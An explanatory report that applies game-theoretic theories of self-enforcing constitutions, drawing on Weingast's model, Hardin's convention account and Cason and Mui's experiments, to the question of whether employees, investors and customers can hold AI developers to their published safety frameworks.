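# Can employees, investors and customers enforce an AI company's safety commitments? The theory of self-enforcing constitutions applied to AI developers

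## Why an AI company's safety promises lack an outside enforcer

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will limit the risks of its models. Most large developers publish their main commitments in one document, called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since followed. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

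No court or regulator enforces most of an AI company's safety commitments. Political theorists have studied a similar problem in governments, some of which obey their constitutions even though no higher authority can make them. One family of explanations is that the people under a government can punish it for overstepping. An AI developer has no subjects, but it needs its employees, investors and customers.

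### What developers promise

The core of a typical framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It promises to test for that capability and says what it will do if a model has it: add safeguards, tighten security against theft, or hold the model back. Anthropic's first policy, for example, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

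Frameworks also contain rules for oversight. Anthropic's current version provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report possible violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be less or more than what they do. The frameworks' wording is a more direct problem for enforcement. Most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big steps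 such as pausing development, so a company could decide not to pause with little risk of breaking its promise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safety frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management that AI companies now use. It adds that outsiders have so far done little to check compliance, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

A developer writes its safety framework voluntarily and can change it by its own decision, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped the commitment to pause. Such an amendment differs from a breach, which is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can therefore often avoid a breach by amending the framework first.

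*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and found 306 existing commitments that had changed in substance. In 230 cases (75%), the developer had weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Developers also added 173 new commitments. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of all material changes on a strict reading, and did not mention 30% even in general terms on a lenient one. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, though other models coding a sample reached similar figures.

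*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, concludes that there is no forum where AI companies must justify their safety decisions.

Law can enforce part of a framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey of the three states. But California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer modify its framework, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce the current text, but the company remains free to change it. Stelling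 and colleagues add that the legal meaning of a "violation" is still unclear. Employees, investors and customers are left to police what the law does not cover, above all vague promises and the decision to weaken a framework.

### Contracts and constitutions

When a builder signs a contract to finish a roof by June and leaves it half done, the homeowner can sue. A court can award damages, and if the builder doesn't pay, the state can seize the builder's van. This works even if the builder doesn't want to comply, because a more powerful outside party can enforce the contract.

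A constitution has no outside enforcer. It limits the government, but the government commands the police and officials who would have to enforce those limits. In *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014), the political theorist Russell Hardin made this a leading objection to calling a constitution a social contract, because contracts are enforced by a third party, usually the state, and a constitution has no such party.

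*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) argues that a court is not an outside enforcer of a constitution, because it is itself a branch of the government and has no money or soldiers of its own to use against the others. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) concludes for the same reason that judicial review still leaves unexplained why powerful officials listen to judges. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Thomas Hobbes had gone further in 1651, arguing that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound," because a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him is free of it whenever he likes.

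Hobbes's sentence fits a safety framework rather well, since the developer writes the rules, interprets them, judges its own compliance in most cases, and can repeal them. But a company is not sovereign. It is subject to courts and police, and a legislature could make any safety promise it chose legally enforceable, as California has begun to do. The lack of an outside enforcer, which is permanent for a government, is therefore something the law could change for an AI developer. A theory of constitutions can help explain what might hold a developer to its word in the meantime, but it gives no reason to think that legislation would be useless.

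In a study of seventeenth-century England excerpted in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can readily revise it than when the sovereign cannot. They say a ruler can become believable either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that leave no room for breaking the rules. They report that rulers very seldom managed the first, in large part because the need for money eventually pushed them into breaking their agreements.

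### Promises that enforce themselves

When no outsider can compel a ruler to keep a rule, the rule can still hold if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does best by keeping it, given what it expects of the others. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) apply this idea to democracy, which they argue survives only if everyone with the power to disrupt it has an incentive not to. For example, an incumbent who loses an election must prefer leaving office to trying to stay. They put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years, so the condition evidently fails often.

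Theorists differ over where the incentive to follow a constitution comes from. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, attributes it to citizens' ability to act together against a ruler who oversteps, whereas Hardin attributes it to the difficulty everyone would have in settling on new rules.

Obedience alone does not show that a rule constrains anyone. Goldsmith and Levinson observe that many constitutional rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening." Similarly, an AI developer that promises to withhold a dangerous model, and never builds one, has kept its word without giving anything up. Evidence that a commitment constrains a developer has to come from cases in which keeping it would have required a significant sacrifice.

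### Five terms from game theory

Explanations of this kind use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A simple example, a cold block of flats, is enough to introduce them.

Suppose twenty tenants share a building whose landlord has let the boiler fail, and all they can do about it is withhold rent. The landlord will repair the boiler if at least twelve tenants withhold rent, but will evict those who withheld it if fewer do.

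An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. If all twenty tenants are paying rent, one who stops will face eviction and still have no heat. Everyone paying is therefore an equilibrium, even though all twenty would prefer a successful strike.

In a coordination game, each person's best choice is to do what enough others do, so more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium, is possible. Suppose twenty tenants with a broken boiler are considering a rent strike, and anyone who sits out a successful strike will be shunned by the neighbours. Each tenant then wants to strike if at least eleven others will, and to pay the rent if fewer will. The game has two equilibria, one in which nobody strikes and one in which all twenty do. The tenants want the same things and have the same broken boiler in both, so which one occurs depends on what they expect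 one another to do.

The free-rider problem arises when people can enjoy the result of a joint effort without contributing to it. If tenants who don't strike are no longer shunned, and strikers get a few months of threatening letters even when they win, a tenant who counts twelve other strikers will get the heat anyway and does better by paying rent. A strike of exactly twelve could hold, because it would fail if any one of them dropped out, but every tenant would rather be among the eight who don't strike. This problem is harder than the coordination game, in which tenants need good reason to expect each other to act. Free riders may expect the others to act and stay out for that very reason, so they also need some reward for joining or some penalty for staying out.

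Tenants may disagree about how cold it must be before a strike is justified. One might think 15 degrees and another 19. If the landlord promised 18 in the lease, most tenants will expect the others to treat 18 as the line, including those who would have picked another number. That makes 18 a focal point, an outcome or rule that people expect one another to settle on because it stands out. Goldsmith and Levinson suggest that the text of the US Constitution gets part of its authority from being useful in this way.

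A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each tenant in a freezing building can read a thermometer, but can't tell from it how cold the neighbours are or whether they realise that the whole building is freezing. Private letters listing the temperature in every flat would inform all twenty tenants, but each would still be unsure who else had opened theirs. A notice in the lobby, where tenants see one another reading it, would remove that doubt.

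### Who could punish a developer

In this report, a developer's stakeholders are the three groups that can withhold something it needs. Employees supply labour, and they can refuse a task or leave for a rival. Investors supply capital, and some can vote on who runs the company. Customers supply revenue.

Of the three groups, employees have the closest counterpart in political history. González de Lara, Greif and Jha argue in *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that administrators often restrained rulers in practice, because rulers needed them to carry out policies. The usual account, in which citizens rise together against abuse, often misses this check. An AI developer depends on engineers to train its models much as a king depended on tax collectors to raise taxes.

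In *Government Clubs and Constitutions* (2011), the economist Peter Leeson argues that private clubs keep their own constitutions because their owners profit from doing so, because clubs compete, and because people can choose the club whose rules suit them. Governments, Leeson says, lack these features. An AI developer has all of them to some degree, which suggests that it should find self-enforcing rules easier than a government does. But competition protects only the rules that people will pay for, and a buyer may care more about a model's abilities than about how careful its developer is. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that competition instead discourages safety work, because the work costs money and rivals who skip it can undercut a company that pays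 for it.

Whether stakeholders can enforce a commitment, then, depends on four conditions, all of which the cold building already contains.

1. There must be an agreed line, like the 18 degrees in the lease. People who disagree about what counts as a breach will not respond to the same event.
2. They must share the knowledge that the developer has crossed it. Private suspicion is not enough if each person doubts that the others have noticed.
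3. Enough of them must take part. The number needed is the participation threshold, twelve in the building, and free riding can keep a group below it even when everyone is angry.
4. The punishment must cost the developer more than the breach brings in.

An inequality shows how the conditions fit together. Let *G* be the developer's gain from breaking a commitment, *L* its loss if stakeholders punish it, and *p* its own estimate of the probability that they will. The threat of punishment deters the developer when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If a breach would bring in $1 billion by getting a model to market early, and punishment would cost $5 billion, the developer will hold back only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%. The line, the shared knowledge and the number of participants all affect *p*, and the severity of the punishment is *L*. If employees cannot agree that anyone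 broke a promise, *p* is close to zero, and even their power to ruin the company will deter very little.

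## How citizens can hold a ruler to limits in Weingast's model

The threat of punishment deters a ruler only if the ruler thinks punishment is likely. In Weingast's 1997 model, it can be unlikely even when citizens hate what the ruler is doing and would win if they acted together, because the ruler can mistreat some citizens and leave the rest alone. The rest then have little reason to take risks for the victims. The model also shows when they would take those risks, and why writing down limits on the ruler can help.

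### The game

The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups' rights, violate one group's, or violate both. Weingast calls a violation a transgression, which is the ruler's equivalent of a breach. The usual example is seizing property.

Both groups see what the ruler has done. Each then chooses whether to acquiesce or challenge the ruler, without knowing what the other will choose. A group that challenges, for example through a tax strike or a rebellion, suffers losses whether or not the challenge succeeds. It succeeds only if both groups take part, so a group that challenges alone suffers those losses without changing the outcome.

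Cason and Mui (2012) turned Weingast's game into a laboratory experiment in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, and their payoffs illustrate how it works. When the ruler violates a group's rights, that group loses 6 points, of which the ruler collects 3 and the other 3 are wasted. A ruler who violates the rights of only one group gives 1 of those 3 collected points to the other group as a bribe. A group that challenges the ruler loses 1 point. Each cell of the table gives the points for the ruler, then A, then B.

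| Ruler's choice | Both acquiesce | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Violate A's rights | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Violate B's rights | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Violate both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler respects both groups' rights and neither group challenges, the three players have 22 points in total. Violating one group's rights increases the ruler's payoff but cuts the total to 19, and violating both groups' rights cuts it to 16.

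### When the breach hurts both groups

Suppose the ruler has violated both groups' rights. If A expects B to acquiesce, A gets 2 points by acquiescing and 1 by challenging, so it acquiesces. If A expects B to challenge, A gets 7 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing, so it challenges. B faces the same choice. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both groups challenge the ruler and one in which both acquiesce, and both groups prefer the first.

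A does not need to be certain that B will join. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B challenges. A then expects 7*q* + 1(1 − *q*) points from challenging and 2 from acquiescing, so it should challenge when *q* is above 1/6. This threshold is low because a failed challenge leaves A only 1 point worse off than acquiescing. Rulers raise the threshold for everyone else when they jail the first people to protest. If such punishment cut a lone challenger's payoff to −3, A would need to think B more likely than not to join.

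### When the breach hurts one group

If the ruler violates only A's rights, B has 9 points, including the bribe. Challenging would leave B with 8 points if A stays passive and 7 if A joins in, so B does better by acquiescing whatever A does. A can work this out, and since a lone challenge would take A from 2 points to 1, A acquiesces too.

B is a bystander group here, because the breach does not hurt it but punishment cannot work without its help. B would refuse to help even without the bribe, since it would have 8 points by staying out and 7 by joining a successful challenge. The bribe makes its refusal more certain. A promise by B to support A would not help either. If B cares only about its own points, it will break the promise, and A knows this.

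The ruler can exploit B's position. Even if A and B were certain to unite against a ruler who violated both groups' rights, the ruler could still get 8 points by violating only one group's rights, compared with 6 for respecting both. So in a single round, respecting everyone's rights is never an equilibrium. A landlord whose twenty tenants have broken heating could do the same by repairing it in nine of the flats. Only eleven tenants would then have a grievance, and a rent strike needs twelve.

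### Why a bystander might help when the game repeats

Weingast's way out is that the players will meet again. B may help A today so that A will help B later.

Each group could follow a trigger strategy, a rule under which a single failure to cooperate changes behaviour permanently. Under this strategy, each group challenges every violation, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever fails to do so, both stop resisting, and the ruler violates both groups' rights in every period from then on.

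Whether this threat works depends on three quantities. Let *L* be what a group loses each period the ruler violates its rights, and *c* what it loses by joining a challenge. Let *δ* (delta) be the weight a group puts on the next period compared with this one. A *δ* of 0.9 means a loss next period matters 90% as much as the same loss today, and a loss two periods away matters 81% as much (0.9 × 0.9).

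A bystander that helps pays *c* now. A bystander that shirks saves *c* but loses *L* in every later period, because nobody will defend it again. Those later losses add up to

*δL* + *δ*²*L* + *δ*³*L* + … = *δL*/(1 − *δ*).

The bystander helps when *c* is no greater than this sum, or equivalently when *δ* is at least *c*/(*L* + *c*). If *L* is 3 and *c* is 1, *δ* must be at least 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the future losses are worth 0.75/0.75 = 1, which equals the cost of helping. At 0.2 they are worth only 0.75, so the bystander does not help.

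The payoffs in the table give the same threshold through a different calculation. B loses 2 points by helping, 1 for the challenge and 1 for the bribe it gives up. An abandoned group gets 2 points instead of 8, a loss of 6 in every period. The required *δ* is therefore 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25, the figure that Cason and Mui report. Without the bribe it would be 1/(6 + 1), or about 0.14, so a fairly small bribe nearly doubles the patience that a bystander needs.

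Most people care about next year far more than a threshold of 0.25 requires, but that threshold assumes that an abandoned bystander becomes a victim in every later period. If the bystander expects that to happen in only one period in ten, its expected loss per period falls from 3 to 0.3, and the required *δ* rises to about 0.77. A group that feels sure the ruler will never turn on it has no selfish reason to help, however patient it is.

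The result also depends on other assumptions. Both groups must notice a violation and agree that it is one, and each must be able to tell whether the other helped. A joint challenge must always succeed, and each group must act as if it were one person.

The groups must also carry out their threat to abandon a shirker, even though doing so hurts them both. Once B has let A down, both would gain by forgiving each other and starting again. But if B expects to be forgiven, it has less to fear from shirking.

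Cason and Mui add a complication that Weingast left out. When the game is repeated, citizens can remember who helped them, but the ruler can also remember who joined a challenge. Suppose the ruler violates A's rights and B joins the challenge. In the next period the ruler can make B the victim and offer A the bribe. If A accepts, B becomes the permanent victim for having helped A. Even a bystander who dislikes injustice enough to accept a loss to resist it may hold back, because it does not know whether the group it is rescuing would help it in return.

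### What a constitution adds

Mutual defence requires the two groups to call the same acts violations, and people tend to disagree when an act hurts some and helps others. If the king seizes the estates of A's leaders, A sees theft, while B may see the lawful punishment of traitors. B then stays out and doesn't think it has shirked. A thinks B has betrayed it and refuses to help the next time. The alliance collapses, although neither group meant to break it. Weingast argues that citizens in such different positions find it hard to agree on a common definition without some central device.

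A constitution can be that device. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) describes Weingast's constitutional limits as "red lines" that coordinate opposition to the ruler. Writing the limits down changes what A and B expect of each other without changing any of the numbers in the table.

In a passage that the economics website Econlib reproduces, Weingast says rival elites typically set the limits on a ruler through a pact, in which they compromise over the political rules and citizens' rights. To be self-enforcing, he says, a pact must first of all create focal solutions of "structure-and-process", meaning rules about how a government may make its decisions. Such rules are useful because rivals can apply them without agreeing on policy. For example, two parties that disagree about whether a tax is fair can usually agree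 on whether Parliament voted for it.

According to the same passage, successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics. This matters especially for bystanders, because a group that fears ruin if its opponents win an election will tolerate a lot from a ruler who keeps those opponents down. If the constitution protects what the group values most, whoever is in office, the group risks less by defending its opponents' rights.

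Public rules can also coordinate the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply the idea to administrators whose government asks them to take part in human rights abuses. An official is much safer refusing along with most colleagues than refusing alone. Dragu and Polborn argue that a human rights law can help officials predict whether their colleagues will refuse, provided the law is common knowledge. Publicising such a law could therefore improve a government's behaviour even if no court ever applies it.

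### England in 1688

Weingast's main historical case is the Glorious Revolution, in which England replaced one king with another and set new limits on the crown.

The two parties in English politics in the early 1680s were the Whigs, who had tried to stop King Charles II's Catholic brother, James, from inheriting the throne, and the Tories, who had defended James's right to it. Charles retaliated by revoking the charters of towns where the Whigs were strong and putting Tories in charge. The Tories went along with this and gained from it, much as group B does when it takes the bribe.

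James became king in 1685 and turned on the Tories as well. He claimed a power to suspend laws, gave offices to Catholics in defiance of statute, and dismissed Tories who would not support him. He was now violating both groups' rights instead of one's, and in Weingast's model this is the only kind of breach that two self-interested groups can unite against when the game is played just once. In June 1688 seven prominent men from both parties invited James's Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene. William landed with an army in November. Many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France.

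Parliament's Declaration of Rights of February 1689, which became law that December as the Bill of Rights, made it illegal for the crown to suspend laws or raise taxes without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about almost everything else, but they then shared a list of acts that either party could recognise as a breach even when the other was the victim. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses the Glorious Revolution as an example of how constitutions often arise from crises.

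The Glorious Revolution fits the model closely but is a weak test of it. Weingast had written about the revolution with Douglass North in 1989, years before he published the model, so the model predicted nothing about it that he did not already know. The model also leaves out outside powers, and nobody can say whether Whigs and Tories would have brought James down without William's several thousand Dutch soldiers.

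Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215, broke down into civil war within months, but later kings reissued much of the same text and it lasted. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* concludes that the original failed to meet all of the theory's conditions for self-enforcement, while the reissued charter met them all and did constrain the government. Since the two versions shared so much wording, the difference must have come largely from the political situation. However, this is a single pair of cases, and the study uses it both to explain the charter and to judge the theory.

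### Laboratory tests

Unlike history, an experiment can be rerun with one condition changed. Cason and Mui report an experiment with 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, including 144 from an earlier study of theirs. The students played in groups of three, one as the ruler and two as citizens, for at least 48 rounds. The instructions used neutral words instead of terms like "ruler" and "rights". Players earned real money, typically 25 to 40 US dollars at Purdue.

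Cason and Mui varied how long a group of three stayed together. Some students got randomly chosen partners every round, some kept the same partners for eight rounds, and some kept them for all fifty. In a fourth arrangement, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups if it landed on eight, so a group always had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing.

In half of the treatments, after seeing the ruler's move, each citizen also sent the other a message stating whether he or she intended to challenge. The messages were not binding, and the ruler could not see them.

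The table gives the averages after round 20, when players had learned the game. "Joint resistance" is how often both citizens challenged a violation of one citizen's rights. "Violations" is how often rulers violated anyone's rights.

| How long groups stayed together | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages | Violations, no messages | Violations, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
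| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Seven-in-eight chance of another round | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Fifty rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

The die-roll groups come closest to Weingast's repeated game. Their seven-in-eight chance of another round works like a *δ* of 0.875, far above the theory's threshold of 0.25. Without messages, rulers in those groups still violated someone's rights 88% of the time, which is not a statistically significant improvement on the 92.5% among students whose partners changed every round. Passing the threshold makes good behaviour by the ruler possible, but it gives citizens no particular reason to expect each other to resist.

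Messages had a larger effect. A non-binding message cut violations from 92.5% to 75.3% among students whose partners changed at random every round, the closest the experiment came to a single-round game. Repetition alone reduced violations by about as much. If everyone cared only about money, messages should not have this effect, because a bystander's promise to help would be worthless. Cason and Mui attribute the effect to some people disliking seeing a ruler cheat someone and being willing to pay to stop it. A message lets the victim find out whether the bystander is one of them.

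When the bystander did not signal an intention to challenge, joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time, whatever the victim had said. When both the victim and the bystander signalled that intention, joint resistance followed in 48% to 70% of cases. Victims complain in any event, so their messages carry little information, but a victim can judge from the bystander's message whether a challenge has a chance.

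Fuller communication helped even more. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let players write freely to each other instead of sending a restricted signal. Successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%.

Rulers in the experiments also learned to punish bystanders who helped the victim. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the ruler kept violating rights to the end or nearly so. In nine of these games, only the bystander had challenged the first violation, and in eight of those nine the ruler targeted that bystander next. Yet citizens also won through bystander resistance. The bystander had resisted in 26 of the 30 eight-round games in which the ruler tried to single out one citizen and later gave up.

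To measure how much the fear of retaliation mattered, Cason and Mui shuffled the citizens' labels every round in one version, so that the ruler could not tell who had helped. The share of bystanders who challenged the ruler rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and the rate of joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Anonymity increased resistance more than messages did in groups that lasted equally long. Cason and Mui infer that political leaders and managers have a reason to watch what their subordinates say to one another.

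The participants were students playing for small sums, and a victim never needed more than one other person's help. Real victims usually need many allies and risk far more than a dollar or two, though they also have more time to talk and more reason to care. The results are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

### Objections to the model

The repeated game has so many equilibria that the theory does not predict very much. In one equilibrium the ruler respects everyone, but Cason and Mui point out that there is another in which the ruler robs group A in every period. If B never helps, A has no reason to fight, and B has no selfish reason to start helping, even if the players are very patient.

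One reply is that real outcomes vary this way too. Countries with similar written constitutions end up with very different governments. Laboratory groups also differed widely. In sessions where students kept the same partners for fifty rounds and could exchange messages, the share of rounds with a violation ranged from 10% to 94%. Each session had only nine players, so some of that spread is chance, but it is roughly what one would expect if people in identical circumstances can settle into opposite habits.

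Another reply, from Naqvi and colleagues, is to change the model so that it has only one equilibrium. In their version, the ruler depends on civil servants and police, who can refuse unlawful orders but may be punished for it later. The law forbids this punishment, so an official who expects the ruler to go back to obeying the law can refuse fairly safely. When enough officials refuse, the ruler does better by backing down, as they expected.

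Naqvi and colleagues then add some uncertainty about how much the ruler wants to break the law. In models of this type, some officials are confident enough that the ruler will back down that they refuse to cooperate regardless of what the others do. Slightly less confident officials expect those refusals and refuse too, and the reasoning spreads until only one outcome is left. The ruler obeys the law in that outcome only if people's belief in the constitution is strong enough to begin with. They also assume that nobody can lawfully change the rule and that everyone can see clearly when the ruler has broken it, which is optimistic for most promises.

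A deeper objection is that the model does not explain where focal points come from. It shows that A and B can defend a line once they agree on it, but not how they come to agree. Weingast's historical answer is that a crisis frightens rival elites into a pact. That is plausible for 1689, but plenty of crises end in dictatorship, and the model does not predict which ones will produce a pact. Bargaining over a pact is also a conflict, since each group wants the line drawn where it protects that group best. Hardin avoids part of this problem, since in his view people may keep to a rule, however it arose, simply because changing it would be hard.

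The model also treats each group as a single actor. A real group faces the free-rider problem among its own members before it tries to coordinate with the other group.

Cason and Mui later repeated their experiment with a group in place of each individual player. Rulers violated rights, and citizens resisted, at the same rates as before. This eases the worry that groups might reason differently from individuals. It does less to address the worry about free riders, because the members of a group that makes a joint decision in a laboratory are already acting together.

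Outside the laboratory, a group resisting a ruler needs some way to discipline members who defect. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes the problem this can create for elites, who need to deter the state from abusing its power but rely on that same state to discipline defectors among themselves. Medieval merchant guilds avoided this problem because they could punish members who broke a boycott without a ruler's help. Groups without such an organisation must rely on members who are willing to act at a loss to themselves. In Cason and Mui's experiments, such members made a difference mainly when others could identify them and the ruler could not.

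## Hardin's view of a constitution as a convention

In Weingast's model, a ruler respects limits because citizens would punish a breach even at some loss to themselves. But Russell Hardin thought that most constitutions last because people have arranged their lives around the existing order, and moving everyone to another one would be so hard that nearly all of them go along with it, including many who dislike it. Hardin made this argument in "Why a Constitution?" (1989), developed it in *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999) and returned to it in *Social Yes; Contract No*.

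### Why a constitution is not a contract

Hardin objects to calling a constitution a contract for reasons beyond the lack of an outside enforcer. A contract usually governs an exchange, in which each side would like to receive its share without giving anything up. A constitution mainly gets everyone to use the same arrangement when several would work. It also has to exist before contracts can. A homeowner and a builder, for example, can bind each other only because courts and property law already exist.

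Suppose a new country has a northern and a southern language group, and its courts and offices can work in only one language. Each cell of the table gives the yearly benefit to northerners, then to southerners.

| | Southerners use the northern language | Southerners use the southern language |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners use the northern language | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Northerners use the southern language | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

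This is a coordination game with two good equilibria, and the groups disagree about which is better. Suppose they settle on the northern language because the capital happens to be in the north. Using it then becomes a convention, a regular pattern of behaviour that people follow because others do. A southerner who files a lawsuit in the southern language can't proceed because the clerk can't read it, not because the clerk wants to punish anyone or defend the constitution. In *Social Yes; Contract No*, Hardin argues that conventions often make things harder in this way, "more or less automatically", for anyone who goes against them.

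The arrangement benefits everyone, since even southerners get 2 instead of the 0 they would get from a deadlock. But northerners get 3 every year, only because of where the capital is. Hardin judges mutual advantage by comparing life under an order with life in disorder, so an arrangement can be mutually advantageous and still very unequal.

### What it costs to change the order

Southerners would still rather have 3 than 2. Whether they should fight for it depends on how long the fight would last. Set *δ*, the weight they put on next year, at 0.9. Going along with the northern language is worth

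2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*) = 20.

If southerners hold out for their own language and win after *T* years of deadlock, they get nothing during those years and 3 a year afterwards. That is worth 30 × 0.9^*T*, which is 21.9 for a three-year deadlock and 19.7 for a four-year one. Accepting the northern language at once is worth 20, so even if southerners were certain to win, four years of paralysed courts would outweigh a permanent 50% improvement. If they had only an even chance of winning, and had to return to the northern language if they lost, three years would be too long.

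This result doesn't depend on anyone threatening the southerners. The calculation also overstates their prospects because it treats them as one person, when each southerner would have to guess whether enough others would hold out too.

Countries do seem reluctant to replace rules they already have. Galligan and Versteeg (2013), introducing national case studies in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, find that constitution-makers often keep old arrangements when they could change them, even ones a colonial power imposed. Iceland, for example, long kept much of what Denmark had given it. One contributor to their book calls this "constitutional laziness".

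Klochko and Ordeshook point out in *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design* that election laws tend to last when only elected politicians can change them, because those politicians won under the existing law. An old rule may therefore survive because changing it would burden everyone, or because it suits the few people who could change it.

### Acquiescence

Hardin called going along with a political order "acquiescence". In *Interview with Russell Hardin* (Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, 2013), he contrasted it with consent, which a person actively gives, for example by signing the papers for a house. A voter whose party loses an election does not consent to the winners' government in that sense. The winners will govern anyway, and the voter lives with it. Hardin put the roughly 40% of Americans who don't vote in the same position, and compared citizens with modern shareholders, who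 own a company but often know little about what it does.

The idea comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked in *On Government* why people submit to authority. The governed always outnumber their governors and could overpower them, so rulers have, in Hume's words, "nothing to support them but opinion". The most important opinion is that people are better off with a government than without one.

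Hume did not think this amounted to a promise. He rejected some philosophers' argument that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. One might as well say, he replied, that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he hasn't jumped into the sea. Hume also argued, in a summary by the philosopher of law Edmundson, that basing government on a promise only raises the question of why promises bind anyone. If the answer is that society could not manage without them, the same answer justifies government directly, so the promise is unnecessary.

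Hardin's account involves two conventions. Officials coordinate on a way of governing, and the population has its own convention of acquiescing in what they do. Galligan and Versteeg stress that a constitutional order needs both. It can fail because the population refuses to go along with officials who have all the institutions they need, or because a government that the population accepts is too corrupt or divided to govern.

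The evidence is mixed on whether constitutions work better when the public helps write them, as we would expect if constitutions drew their strength from agreement. Japan's post-war constitution has worked well although the public had almost no part in writing it, while Eritrea consulted its people widely and did not get a working system of government. Galligan and Versteeg also cite research that links public involvement to longer-lasting constitutions, but caution that the involvement may not be the cause.

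### How this differs from Weingast

Weingast's citizens have to make sacrifices to keep a ruler within limits, and some may decide that it isn't worth it. In Hardin's account, the consequences of breaking a constitution follow automatically, so people have to do much less. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. Judges, tax officials and generals each want to take orders from whomever the others will treat as president. If they all expect that to be the winner, they will ignore the loser's orders, even if none of them intends to punish anyone. Free riding is hardly a problem, because officials who ignored the winner would only make their own jobs impossible.

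The protection is narrower, though, because it works only against a president who departs from the pattern that officials rely on. A president who holds office lawfully and sends the police to harass a minority may leave that pattern intact. Taxes still come in and the courts still open, so the president faces few automatic consequences. Someone would have to decide to defend the minority, and Hardin's account gives no reason to expect that anyone will. Weingast's model addresses this problem.

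Weingast's account of the Glorious Revolution looks at how two rival parties came to unite against James II. Hardin focuses on how everyone else acquiesced afterwards, when the English and Scottish parliaments gave the throne to William and Mary. Both accounts can be right, since a few people may resist a ruler while the rest wait to see who ends up in charge.

### Objections

Hardin's account is much better at explaining why an order lasts than at judging whether it is fair. Critics complain that by its standard the Soviet Union, Taliban-ruled Afghanistan and Belarus all count as successes. Galligan and Versteeg accept this and reply that an unappealing system of government is still a system of government. Hardin wrote that convention gives a government its "power (not its right) to rule", which answers the charge that he was defending tyrants. His distinction also means that long acquiescence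 is not evidence of approval. *Constitutional catallaxy*, a later paper on the same theme, states explicitly that people can acquiesce in a framework of government without truly accepting it.

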